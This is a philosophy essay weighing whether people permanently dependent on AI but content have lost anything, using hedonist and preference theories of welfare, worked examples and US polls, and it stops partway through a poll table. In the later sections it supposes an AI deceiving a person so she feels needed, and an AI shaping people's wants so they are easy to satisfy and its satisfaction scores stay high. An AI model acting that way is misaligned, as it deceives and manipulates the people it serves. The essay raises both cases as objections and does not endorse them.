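# The welfarist case that a contented humanity dependent on AI has lost nothing

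## What a contented humanity dependent on AI is, and what could count as a loss

Contented dependence is a possible future in which humanity permanently relies on artificial intelligence (AI) for what it needs, could not manage without it, and is satisfied with life. Researchers who catalogue the risks of AI usually treat something close to this as an outcome to avoid, but it is harder to say whom it would harm. Some philosophers hold that only having less pleasure makes a life go worse, and others that only having more frustrated desires does. On either view, the people in this future seem to have lost nothing. This argument, the welfarist case, is stronger than it first sounds, partly because people who worry about dependence have often not said what kind of loss they mean.

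### The scenario

The scenario assumes that humanity depends on AI permanently and that AI reliably provides food, medicine, shelter and protection. It also assumes that human skills have decayed so far that people could not run a power grid or a hospital if the machines stopped, and that people are content with their lives and would not choose to live otherwise.

Dependence on AI can be permanent even if a society keeps the legal right to switch its AI systems off, because it may be unable to use that right. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. Backup systems, human experts and rehearsed procedures for switching over would all make stopping easier. A society that maintained these might use AI for nearly everything, but it would not be in contented dependence.

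The loss of skills is more familiar, since few people today could grow a year's food. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that writing, numeracy and computing all changed what people did with their own minds. It says the danger is "unstructured delegation", where AI systems take over judging and evaluating while people find no new practices that maintain those abilities. The scenario assumes that this has happened. Early evidence points in that direction, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the two effects in its title. But those effects are far short of a civilization forgetting how to run itself, and the same paper acknowledges that there is little evidence on how a slow decline would unfold.

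### Where the worry comes from

The worry is usually called enfeeblement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people who leave ever more work to machines will lose the know-how to maintain their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, quotes this phrase but argues that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Rousse thinks the deeper danger is that people will lose the capacity to care about anything and end up passive and uninterested. But people choose to go on cruises and enjoy them, so a defender of the welfarist case will ask what is wrong with being a passenger if everyone is content.

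*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards. In its account, organizations cede control to AI to keep up, displaced workers find it hard to return to work, and people have little reason to learn anything. Humanity then loses the ability to govern itself. The paper illustrates this with the film *WALL-E*. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the film's humans in more detail. They are too weak to walk, get all their nutrition from drinks that robots bring, and change the color of their clothes as soon as a new one comes into style.

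*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) also considers a society that provides for everyone whom AI has put out of work. People in this scenario give up one function after another because it is convenient. There is no coup, and nobody need decide on a handover, a deliberate grant of lasting authority to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that humanity in such a state "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". The claim about flourishing presupposes some account of what flourishing is. The claim about control may be correct and still leave open whether control matters to people who are happy without it.

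*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the literature, similarly groups several different harms under loss of human agency, including feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and becoming cognitively enfeebled. People in contented dependence do not feel disempowered, so anyone who still sees a harm has to say what it consists of.

One answer is that the harm comes later. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, worry that weakened people and institutions will mismanage the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left them. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), enfeeblement builds up through individually rational choices, and a society may notice the danger only when reversal has become practically impossible.

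*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed reason to doubt that the care would last. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs human guards, who might refuse an order. If AI supplies the labor, revenue and security forces, firms and governments lose that reason to look after people. States that live off oil are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and can be less accountable to them. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms but their influence dwindles. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

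If this forecast is right, contented dependence is unstable, and the welfarist case concerns a future that nobody is likely to enjoy for long. Stipulating reliable care sets the forecast aside, without answering it, to isolate a different question. A hedonist agrees that hunger and neglect would be terrible, but disagrees with a further claim by Kulveit and colleagues that even if quality of life never fell below today's level, humanity would have suffered "an enormous loss of human potential", because it could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. A welfarist can fairly ask who bears that loss.

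### Welfare, and three theories of it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines it as what is non-instrumentally good for someone, meaning good in itself rather than because of what it leads to. Money is not part of welfare, because it is good for people only through what it buys. Philosophers' theories of what is non-instrumentally good for people fall into three main families.

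Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. They can count quiet enjoyment and absorption as pleasures, along with thrills. But on their view, something that never affects how a person's life feels cannot make it better or worse.

Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The want must actually be satisfied, so a man who wants a faithful spouse but has an unfaithful one is worse off even if he never finds out. Some, known as informed-desire theorists, count only what a person would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

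Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists commonly include knowledge, achievement and friendship. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to build AI that supports human flourishing. Their paper, *Positive Alignment*, reports a similar list from current research: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. They also recognize the danger of paternalism. Somebody has to write the list, and a system built to promote it could push people toward a good they never chose.

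Suppose Ruth, who is fifty, depends on AI and is content. She has close friends, sleeps well, and spends most days on walks, games and stories that an AI creates for her. As a child she wanted to be a surgeon, but no human has operated on anyone for a century, and the wish faded before she was twelve. She could not explain how her house is heated.

A hedonist would judge Ruth's life excellent because of how her days feel. A preference-satisfaction theorist would also judge that it goes well, since nearly all her wants are fulfilled. On the simplest version of that theory, the surgeon's career doesn't count against her life because she no longer wants it, but a version based on what she would want if she fully understood her situation might give a different result. An objective-list theorist would count her friendships in her life's favor and its lack of knowledge and achievement against it.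 All three agree on the facts about Ruth and disagree only about which of them bear on her welfare.

### What "lost nothing" can mean

Welfarism, the view that outcomes are better or worse only because of the welfare of those in them, is distinct from all of these theories. Objective-list theorists and hedonists can both be welfarists, but a hedonist about welfare may also think that a species or a great painting has value that does nobody any good. Saying that humanity has "lost nothing" blurs this distinction, because it answers three questions at once.

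Whether anyone is worse off is a question about particular people, such as Ruth. We can answer it with a theory of welfare, the facts of her life, and something to compare her life with.

On some views, the world can be worse even though nobody in it is worse off. Suppose one possible future has ten people, each with a welfare of 80, and another has those ten and ten more, all at 80. If the smaller future comes about, the extra ten never exist, so nobody is worse off. On totalism, the view that a population's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the smaller future is still worse, because its total is 800 rather than 1,600. On a person-affecting view, which counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone, the smaller future is not worse.

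A contented humanity dependent on AI might have lost something valuable other than welfare, such as self-government or the know-how of a whole civilization, if such things matter apart from what they do for anyone. Welfarists reject this possibility on principle, but others need not. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, allows that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could in principle count toward an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

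### Three baselines

Every loss is relative to a baseline. Greaves, for instance, measures the value of humanity's future against immediate, painless extinction. Anyone who thinks it good that happy people exist will count contented dependence as a vast gain over extinction. Three other baselines matter more here.

Life today is the most natural baseline for judging a loss, and contented dependence compares well with it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a living standard now respectable in a rich country, the 88th percentile in the United States. That would require world output to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He notes that the last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010. Income is not the same as welfare, but for most people alive now this would be a very large improvement.

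A second baseline is a world with the same AI and the same abundance, in which people have also kept their skills and their control. This comparison fits Russell's cruise ship example, because he objects to what the passengers have forgotten rather than to the comforts they enjoy. The last baseline is the best future that humanity could have attained, and claims about lost potential make sense only when the comparison is with something like it.

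The figures below are invented, and score average welfare from 0 to 100 as a hedonist might. Contented dependence gets 80.

| Baseline | Welfare in the baseline | Contented dependence, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Life today | 60 | gain of 20 |
| Same AI, with skills and control kept | 80 | no difference |
| Best attainable future | 95 | loss of 15 |

The same future counts as a gain of 20 in one row and a loss of 15 in another, though nothing about the people in it differs between the rows. Even a strict hedonist has to accept the bottom row if a happier future was attainable, because people can be content without being as happy as possible. The middle row assumes that keeping up one's skills makes people neither happier nor less happy on balance. Contented dependence is better than keeping up those skills if practice is tedious, and worse if people enjoy being good at things.

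A different theory of welfare would change the scores. An objective-list theorist who highly values knowledge and achievement might give contented dependence 55, which would make it a loss even compared with life today. So two people can disagree about whether humanity has lost anything because they hold different theories or because they use different baselines, and the two disputes are easy to confuse.

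### The case in premises

Set out in full, the welfarist case has five premises.

1. Outcomes are better or worse only because of the welfare of those in them. (Philosophical.)
2. Welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, or else only in getting what one wants. (Philosophical.)
3. People in contented dependence have at least as much welfare, measured in one of these ways, as people in the baseline, and there are no fewer of them. (Empirical.)
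4. The care lasts, so premise 3 stays true for later generations. (Empirical.)
5. The right baseline is life today, or life with the same AI and with skills and control kept. It is not the best attainable future. (Philosophical.)

If all five hold, nobody is worse off, the world is no worse, and the skills and control that people no longer have were not valuable in themselves.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. The evidence for or against premises 1 and 2 consists of arguments from theories of welfare and judgements about imagined cases. The best known of these cases is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. An experiment showing that people without demanding work are miserable would not refute hedonism. A hedonist would treat the result as evidence about premise 3 and conclude that contented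 dependence is harder to bring about than it seemed.

Experiments do bear on premise 3, especially those that test whether people need competence and control to be happy, as do observations of people who already live without having to provide for themselves. Premise 4 depends on claims about incentives and institutions, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute, and surveys of how content people are now are weak evidence for or against it. Premise 5 depends on arguments about which comparisons matter and calculations of how large and how happy the long-term future could be.

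The stipulations establish premise 4, but not all of premise 3. Under them, people are satisfied, but a person can be satisfied with a life that holds little pleasure, or have few frustrated wants because he has stopped wanting much. Rousse's passive and uninterested people might report no complaints. A preference-satisfaction theorist would find almost no frustrated wants in their lives, but a hedonist would still have to ask whether they were enjoying themselves.

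## The hedonist argument that nothing is lost

Hedonism gives the simplest version of the welfarist case, because on this view a person's welfare depends only on her lifetime balance of pleasure over pain. If dependence on AI leaves that balance as high as it would otherwise have been, she is no worse off, whatever skills she has lost.

1. A person's lifetime welfare is the sum, over her whole life, of her pleasure minus her pain.
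2. So dependence on AI can change her welfare only by changing that sum.
3. In contented dependence, the sum is at least as high as in the baseline.
4. So she is no worse off, and if the same is true of everyone, nobody is.

The second step follows from the first, and the fourth follows from the rest. An opponent therefore has to reject hedonism or dispute how people in contented dependence would feel.

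### Adding up a life

The sum goes back to Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. To judge an act, he added up the pleasures it produced on one side and the pains on the other, and took the balance. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, pointed out that this assumes pleasures and pains are commensurable, meaning that they stand in definite quantitative relations to each other. For a life of T years, the formula is:

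W = (p₁ − n₁) + (p₂ − n₂) + … + (p_T − n_T)

Here W is lifetime welfare, and p and n are the amounts of pleasure and pain in each year.

Hedonism does not count skills themselves as part of welfare. Bentham explained the value of an estate in land by the pleasures it lets its owner produce and the pains it lets him avert, and a hedonist can explain the value of knowing how to run a hospital in the same way. Once AI reliably produces those pleasures and averts those pains, the knowledge adds only whatever enjoyment people get from having and using it.

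Suppose that Ruth, the contented woman who once wanted to be a surgeon, lives to 80. We can compare her life with the one she would have had as a surgeon in a world with the same AI, where people kept their skills. The numbers are invented, and each yearly figure is pleasure minus pain.

| Years of life | Striving life, per year | Subtotal | Cared-for life, per year | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
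| First 20 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 80 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 100 |
| Next 40 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 160 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 160 |
| Last 20 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 40 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 80 |
| Whole life | | 280 | | 340 |

The surgeon has more intense pleasures, but she also has long shifts and patients who die. Ruth has 120 fewer units of pleasure and 180 fewer units of pain, so she comes out 60 units ahead. A small change in Ruth's yearly pleasure would reverse this result. If it were one unit lower each year after the age of 20, the two lives would tie, and if it were two units lower, she would be 60 units behind.

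Even when Ruth comes out ahead, it is not quite true that she has lost nothing. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, counts an event as harming someone if it makes her life as a whole worse in some respect than it would otherwise have been. By that definition, dependence has harmed Ruth because she missed a surgeon's pleasures, though it has benefited her more. The hedonist should claim only that she has lost nothing on balance. That claim must also hold for each person. If half of humanity gained 60 units each and the other half lost 60 each, the average would stay the same, but billions of people would be worse off.

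Ruth's lead also disappears if her life is compared with the best future she could have had. Suppose she could have had eight units of pleasure and one of pain in every year after the first 20. That life sums to 520, so her actual life is a loss of 180 by comparison, though she would have no complaints in either.

### What counts as pleasure

Which experiences count toward the sum depends on what pleasure is. On felt-quality accounts, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a kind of sensation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Sidgwick also thought of pleasure as feeling, but he could find no single quality, comparable to sweetness, in everything people enjoy. He defined pleasure as feeling that a person apprehends as desirable at the time, considered merely as feeling. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek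 and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism today, read him this way.

On attitude accounts, an experience is a pleasure because the person likes or wants it. Fred Feldman (1997) denied in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* that there is a feeling of "pleasure itself". He later compared sunbathing on a quiet beach with drinking a cold beer on a hot day, and concluded that the two have almost nothing in common as feelings. For Feldman, attitudinal pleasure is enjoying or delighting in something. Bramble replies in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being* that people misjudge their own experience too often for anyone to be sure that pleasures share no feeling. He adds that attitude accounts get the explanation backwards, since people want pleasant experiences because they are pleasant.

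The dispute matters here because an AI could make people content by changing their attitudes. In a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Roger Crisp imagined an oyster whose whole life is mildly pleasant, like floating drunk in a warm bath, and then supposed that it had extremely strong desires for just those experiences. Crisp was using an attitude account in that draft, and he accepted that the stronger desires would make the life better for the oyster. In the published version, Crisp (2006) instead defended the view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone.

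AI systems might teach each generation to want a few comforts very much. On an attitude account, people's welfare would rise as they came to like the comforts more. On a felt-quality account, it would rise only if the comforts came to feel better. Bramble describes a being that cannot experience friendship, love or learning but likes seeing blue as much as people like those things, and he thinks such a being is deeply unfortunate. Many readers will probably agree. If so, the attitude account makes high welfare easy for an AI to produce only because it counts some very limited lives as good.

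### Enjoying a life and approving of it

A contented person may be someone who feels good, or someone who judges that her life is going well. Psychologists often treat subjective well-being as a combination of positive feeling, the absence of negative feeling, and life satisfaction. Crisp argues that the last two are not goods in themselves. He points out that a stone has no negative feelings, and that it is hard to see how satisfaction benefits people unless it is itself pleasant.

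Suppose Ruth has a neighbor, Paul, and both rate their lives at eight out of ten. Paul rates his life highly because he has everything he needs and can't think of any complaints, but his days are flat, with two units of pleasure a year and one of pain. Over 80 years he gets 80 units to Ruth's 340. If welfare were life satisfaction, the two would be equally well off. To a hedonist, Paul has lost 200 units if he too could have had the striving life.

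People can also enjoy things they disapprove of. Bramble imagines a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles and is horrified to catch himself enjoying "Please Please Me". Bramble thinks the pleasure is still good for the man. A hedonist would likewise say that someone who resented being cared for by machines, but enjoyed nearly every day, was doing well.

Contentment may also be only one part of pleasure. In *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, Sizer (2013) draws on neuroscience and animal behavior to argue that two distinct but interacting systems underlie pleasure. She is addressing a debate over whether pleasure is excited engagement during an activity or satisfaction at its completion. People who always had the satisfaction but seldom the engagement would be contented in the ordinary sense and still miss a good deal of pleasure.

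A hedonist who wanted to know how such a society was doing would ask people how they felt at many different moments. But a question can interrupt the absorption it is meant to measure, and people can be wrong about how they feel. Bramble quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which the owner of a whining refrigerator stops noticing the noise and realizes how unpleasant it was only when it stops. If everyone in the society had lived with a faint, constant unease since birth, nobody would report it, because nobody would have felt it stop.

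### Reasons to accept hedonism

The main attraction of hedonism is that it explains why welfare matters to the person who has it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) asks how something can affect a person who never feels its impact. The underlying principle, which Bramble calls the experience requirement, is that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects what their experiences are like.

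Bramble defends the requirement by arguing that if success or fame could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could also benefit them after they died. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously famous after their deaths, and their lives still seem unfortunate. He concludes that nothing can benefit anyone after death, and so nothing can benefit anyone except through experience. He admits that the argument is not decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but be slight, though he can think of no reason why they would always be slight.

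The experience requirement gives the hedonist argument limited support. It excludes only losses that leave everyone's experience exactly as it would have been, such as an unnoticed transfer of formal authority to AI that changes nothing in daily life. When a civilization forgets its skills, people's experiences do change. Ruth never has the absorption of a difficult operation, so her life feels different from how it would have felt, even though she doesn't notice anything missing.

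A second reason to accept hedonism is that it rules out goods that give a person no pleasure. Crisp describes a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances, is virtuous and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life is of any value to her. If he is right, knowledge and achievement are not enough to make a life good, and an objective-list theorist who says Ruth needs more of them has to explain how they would benefit her if she did not enjoy them.

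But the example shows at most that a good life needs pleasure, while the hedonist argument requires pleasure to be enough. Some philosophers hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as hybrid theories, on which achievement and similar goods benefit people, but only those who enjoy or want them. Crisp's novelist is consistent with such a theory, under which Ruth could still be worse off than a surgeon who loved her work. Bramble objects that if a person had both fame and pleasure, then lost the fame without finding out, a hybrid theorist would have to call the loss a harm, even though nothing in the person's experience had changed. This objection will persuade only people who already accept the experience requirement. To many philosophers, Nozick's experience machine seems to refute that requirement, although Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought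 Experiments*, blames status quo bias for most people's reluctance to plug in.

### Whether repeated pleasures count

The formula counts Ruth's pleasure in full for every year in which she enjoys the same things. Bramble rejects this, though he is a hedonist. Someone who watches the same silly sitcom over and over may laugh just as hard each time, he says, but it seems a waste of her time. On his view, a pleasure adds to lifetime welfare in its own right only if it brings something new in kind or degree. Purely repeated pleasures can still be useful, because they relax people and keep them going until the next new one.

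If Bramble is right, contented dependence could go badly even for people who enjoyed every day of it. Forty years of the same agreeable routine would be worth little more than the first few. Ruth would do better because she has close friends, and Bramble thinks friendships keep producing new pleasures as they deepen. He says the same of learning and great art. On his theory, the people most at risk are those whose AI finds out what they like and gives them more of it.

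On Bramble's version, however, a second year of exactly the same toothache would not in itself make a life worse, because he compares lives by the kinds of pleasure and pain in them and the degree of each. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to keep the sum. Ben Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, also disputes Bramble's view that only whole lives can go well or badly. If Bradley is right, it makes sense to ask how well each year of Ruth's life went, which is the approach used in the table.

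### Boredom, habituation and effort

A hedonist who judges a life by its total pleasure minus its total pain still has reason to worry about monotony. Boredom is unpleasant, so it adds to the pain in each year, and habituation reduces the pleasure people get from the same comforts. If the two effects together lowered Ruth's total by just one unit a year after the age of 20, they would cancel her whole advantage over the surgeon.

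Some pleasures also seem to need contrast or effort. Sidgwick mentions a man enjoying rest after fatigue, and people who are never tired cannot have that pleasure. He also thought that study gives the most pleasure to people whose curiosity takes their minds off themselves, and that an artist has to forget the pleasures of creating to get them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this, called the paradox of hedonism, in which people who consciously pursue their own pleasure find it hard to lose themselves in the activities that provide it. So a society that lived by the hedonist argument might enjoy itself less than one whose members thought their hobbies really mattered.

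The natural reply is that a capable AI could supply all of this too, including unfamiliar music, steep mountains, and games just hard enough to be absorbing. People don't need to be the best at something to enjoy it, as chess players have shown in the decades since computers overtook them. Such hobbies also wouldn't end people's dependence on AI, since a society of excellent climbers and chess players could still be unable to run a power grid.

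The reply works less well for pleasures that come from being needed. A surgeon may be satisfied partly because she knows her patient would have died without her. Ruth cannot have that satisfaction if she knows a machine would have done the operation better, so the AI could give it to her only by deceiving her. A hedonist has no objection in principle to deception that leaves everyone happier, but defending contented dependence this way comes close to defending the experience machine.

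An AI might also fail to supply these pleasures even though it could. If its makers trained it to keep people's satisfaction ratings high, it would have no reason to improve Paul's life, because he already rates his life eight out of ten.

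## The argument from satisfied preferences

Preference-satisfaction theorists can defend contented dependence on AI without claiming that anyone enjoys it. If Paul has everything he wants but gets little pleasure from his days, they would say he is doing very well, while a hedonist would say he is doing poorly.

1. A person's welfare depends only on how far she gets what she wants.
2. In contented dependence, people want the life that AI gives them, and they get it.
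3. People in the baseline want many things and miss some of them.
4. So people in contented dependence have at least as much welfare.

The conclusion also requires that a want counts equally wherever it came from, and that satisfying all of a few wants is at least as good as satisfying most of a larger number. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The argument is also based only on the wants of people who live in this future, although many people alive today want a different one.

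### What it is to get what one wants

Economists usually treat a preference as a ranking of options and infer it from choices. If Ruth picks a walk over a concert, an economist will infer that she prefers the walk and say that she is better off with it. An economist's utility function in this sense only gives higher numbers to higher-ranked options, and does not measure how anything feels.

Inferring people's preferences from their choices gives the argument limited support, because choices show only what people prefer among the options they have. People who could not survive without AI do not have the option of living without it, so their continued dependence is no evidence that they prefer it.

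Philosophers more often think of a want as a state of mind, though they disagree about what kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe two accounts that differ on how much Paul wants his dinner. On the more popular account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Paul would certainly complain if his dinner stopped coming, so he wants it, and his want is satisfied. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If Paul takes almost no pleasure in his dinner, he hardly wants it, and getting it adds little to his welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt the hedonic theory, partly because they can conceive of someone who wants to do her duty but takes no pleasure in doing it.

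In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), the philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the preference theory are the same theory. His version of the preference theory counts only what people want for its own sake, and only while they both want it and believe they have it. He argues that taking pleasure in something just is wanting it while believing one has it. When Ruth is out walking with a friend, wants to be there and believes that she is, a hedonist like Fred Feldman and a preference theorist like Heathwood count the same thing. Her wish to be a surgeon doesn't count, because she never believed she had the career while she wanted it.

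This version reaches the hedonist's conclusion but has the same problems. The spouse's infidelity no longer matters if the deceived man never finds out, so an AI could do people good by deceiving them. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood adds that a want counts toward well-being only if it involves some genuine attraction, not merely a disposition to go and get something. That would probably exclude most of Paul's wants, and would make contented dependence harder to achieve than the absence of complaints suggests.

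### Wants that shrink to fit

The best-known objection concerns adaptive preferences, which have shrunk or shifted to fit the options available. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we go only by what the fox wants, he loses nothing by going without grapes. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so his lack of desire cannot show that going without them is fine.

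Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. The fox changes his mind without noticing, by devaluing what he can't reach. People who plan their characters are more likely to see new merit in what they can reach.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a more serious example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), citing a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows called their health ill or indifferent. Sen thought the widows reported less deprivation because they had come to accept it, not because they were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about this until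 a government program encouraged them to see it as wrong. Both writers conclude that governments should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, instead of relying on how satisfied they are.

Unlike the women in Andhra Pradesh, whose hunger a doctor could establish without asking what they wanted, Ruth is healthy and well fed. A critic who thinks her wants have shrunk for the worse has to name something she lacks. There are obvious candidates, such as a surgeon's skill or a share in governing, but lacking them harms her only if they are good for her whether or not she wants them. That is an objective-list theory, which the preference theorist has already rejected. Sen's widows are also an easier case for a preference theorist than Ruth is, because a widow who calls her health fine presumably still wants not to be in pain, and the survey missed that frustrated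 want.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Nearly everyone has some. A short man gives up on professional basketball, and a woman who moves inland loses interest in sailing, and neither seems to have made a mistake. Keeping those wants would have given them a worse time and gained them nothing. Bruckner distinguishes good cases from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the preference. The fox would presumably fail this test if he had to admit to himself why he thinks the grapes are sour.

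### When AI has shaped the wants

Ruth would probably pass. If someone asked her about surgery, she might say it was a child's idea and that she is glad to have her days free. But the AI that makes her stories, and perhaps taught her as a child, also influenced how she thinks about such questions. Her endorsement may come from the same process as the preference it is supposed to check.

AI's influence on Ruth's wants cannot by itself be the damage. Parents and schools also shape what children want and how they later reflect on it, and nobody chooses their first standards. If such influence were enough to make wants defective, everyone's wants would be defective.

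The purpose of the influence offers a more promising distinction. A system meant to keep people satisfied can give them more of what they want, or it can lead them to want what is easy to give. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms already do something like the latter, since an algorithm can maximize clicks by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. A father who steers his daughter away from surgery because nobody will need surgeons is fitting her to the world she will live in, but an AI that does so because modest wants keep its satisfaction scores high is fitting her to its own target.

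Most people will feel that the AI has wronged her and the father has not. Yet she could end up with the same wants in both cases, and get everything she wants. If how well her life goes depends only on what she wants and whether she gets it, then it goes equally well in both cases. A preference theorist who disagrees must add a condition about where wants come from, and the simple four-step argument then no longer works, because step 2 doesn't include that condition.

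Another approach is to reopen the option and see whether the want comes back. Elster suggested that people's wants are less suspect if they were free to do otherwise. If Ruth spent a year in surgical training, with a real prospect of operating on people, and then went back to her walks, her lack of interest in surgery would no longer look like sour grapes. This would work for one person, though it would need patients who agreed to a human surgeon. A civilization that had forgotten how to run its hospitals and power grids could not try independence for a year. It could find out whether its contentment was healthy only by keeping some of those skills, and then it would already be less dependent. Informed-desire theorists try to get around this by asking what Ruth would want if she knew what she was missing.

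### Counting satisfied wants

Even if we ignore where wants come from, we still need a way to compare a person who wants a lot with one who wants little. Suppose Omar lives through the change to contented dependence on AI. At thirty he wants ten things and has six of them: good health, close friends, a happy marriage, a garden, time for music, and skilled work that other people need. He also wants to write a good novel, speak Japanese, sit on the town council and understand how his city's water supply works, but he does none of these. By the time he is sixty, AI does all the skilled work. Omar no longer wants a job and has lost interest in the four things he never did, so he now wants five things and has them all.

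| How we count | At thirty | At sixty | Omar is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wants satisfied | 6 | 5 | worse off |
| Share of wants satisfied | 60% | 100% | better off |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 0 = 5 | better off |
| Number frustrated | 4 | 0 | better off |
| Satisfied, by the wants he had at thirty | 6 | 5 | worse off |
| Satisfied, by the wants he has at sixty | 5 | 5 | the same |

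The last two rows hold Omar's wants fixed and compare only what he gets. Judged by the wants he had at thirty, his life has become worse, because he lost his work and gained nothing on the list. Judged by the wants he has at sixty, his life at thirty was just as good, since it already contained all five things. His later life is no better by either set of wants, so the improvement in the middle rows comes entirely from his no longer wanting what he doesn't get.

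A defender could reply that this is a real improvement, because unfulfilled ambitions bother people. Many do, but that is a point about how Omar feels, which a hedonist would already have counted. The example also favors his earlier life by leaving out some of AI's benefits. In most versions of contented dependence, AI would also cure diseases and spare people much drudgery, so Omar would probably get some things he had wanted at thirty but could not have had then. If it gave him two of them, he would also be better off judged by his earlier wants.

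Wants also differ in strength, so a more careful rule would add up satisfied wants, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. Derek Parfit (1984), in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, argued against any such sum. He imagined injecting someone with a drug that causes an extremely strong desire, every morning, for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, though it would become very painful if unmet for an hour. The injections are not pleasant either, but the person has a free lifetime supply and always gets one at once. Over forty years, the person would satisfy 14,600 very strong desires. By a simple sum, the addiction is one of the best things that could happen to anybody, but hardly anyone would agree to it.

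Measuring welfare by the share of desires satisfied, rather than the number, does not avoid the problem. If Omar at thirty became addicted to a drug, he would be getting seven of the eleven things he wanted instead of six of ten, so his share would rise from 60% to about 64%. An AI could do the same without a drug by regularly giving people small cravings for whatever it was about to bring them, and their welfare would rise by either measure.

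One reply is that only frustration matters, so a satisfied want is no better than no want at all. Christoph Fehige defends this view in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). It correctly implies that the drug is worthless, and it also implies that Omar's life at sixty could not be improved. But it implies the same about his life if he wanted nothing, and it makes an empty planet just as good. Few people who think contented dependence is a good future will want to rely on this view.

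Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which are about all or a large part of one's life, considered as a whole. The addict has thousands of satisfied local desires but a global preference for a life without them. This theory is more believable, and it supports contented dependence if the people living that way prefer their lives as a whole to the alternatives. They probably would, since they are satisfied and know no other way of living, but that brings back the question of how they came to prefer it.

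### The wants of people alive now

The only wants counted so far are those of people like Ruth and Omar at sixty, whom life with AI has already changed. People alive now also have wants about this future, and several American polls from 2026 suggest that many of them oppose it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) reports the results of a Blue Rose Research poll about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) summarizes a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) summarizes one by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports a poll of Americans that Rainie and Anderson conducted for a research center at Elon University.

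| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose (Teslo) | just over 2,000 US adults | living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| | | who should make major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them |
| | | a world without work | 65% oppose it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 (Labow) | 2,140 US adults, margin of error 2.9 points | keeping AI under human control as a government priority | about 80% call it extremely or very important |
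| Bryson Gillette, late September (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered US voters | companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose it |
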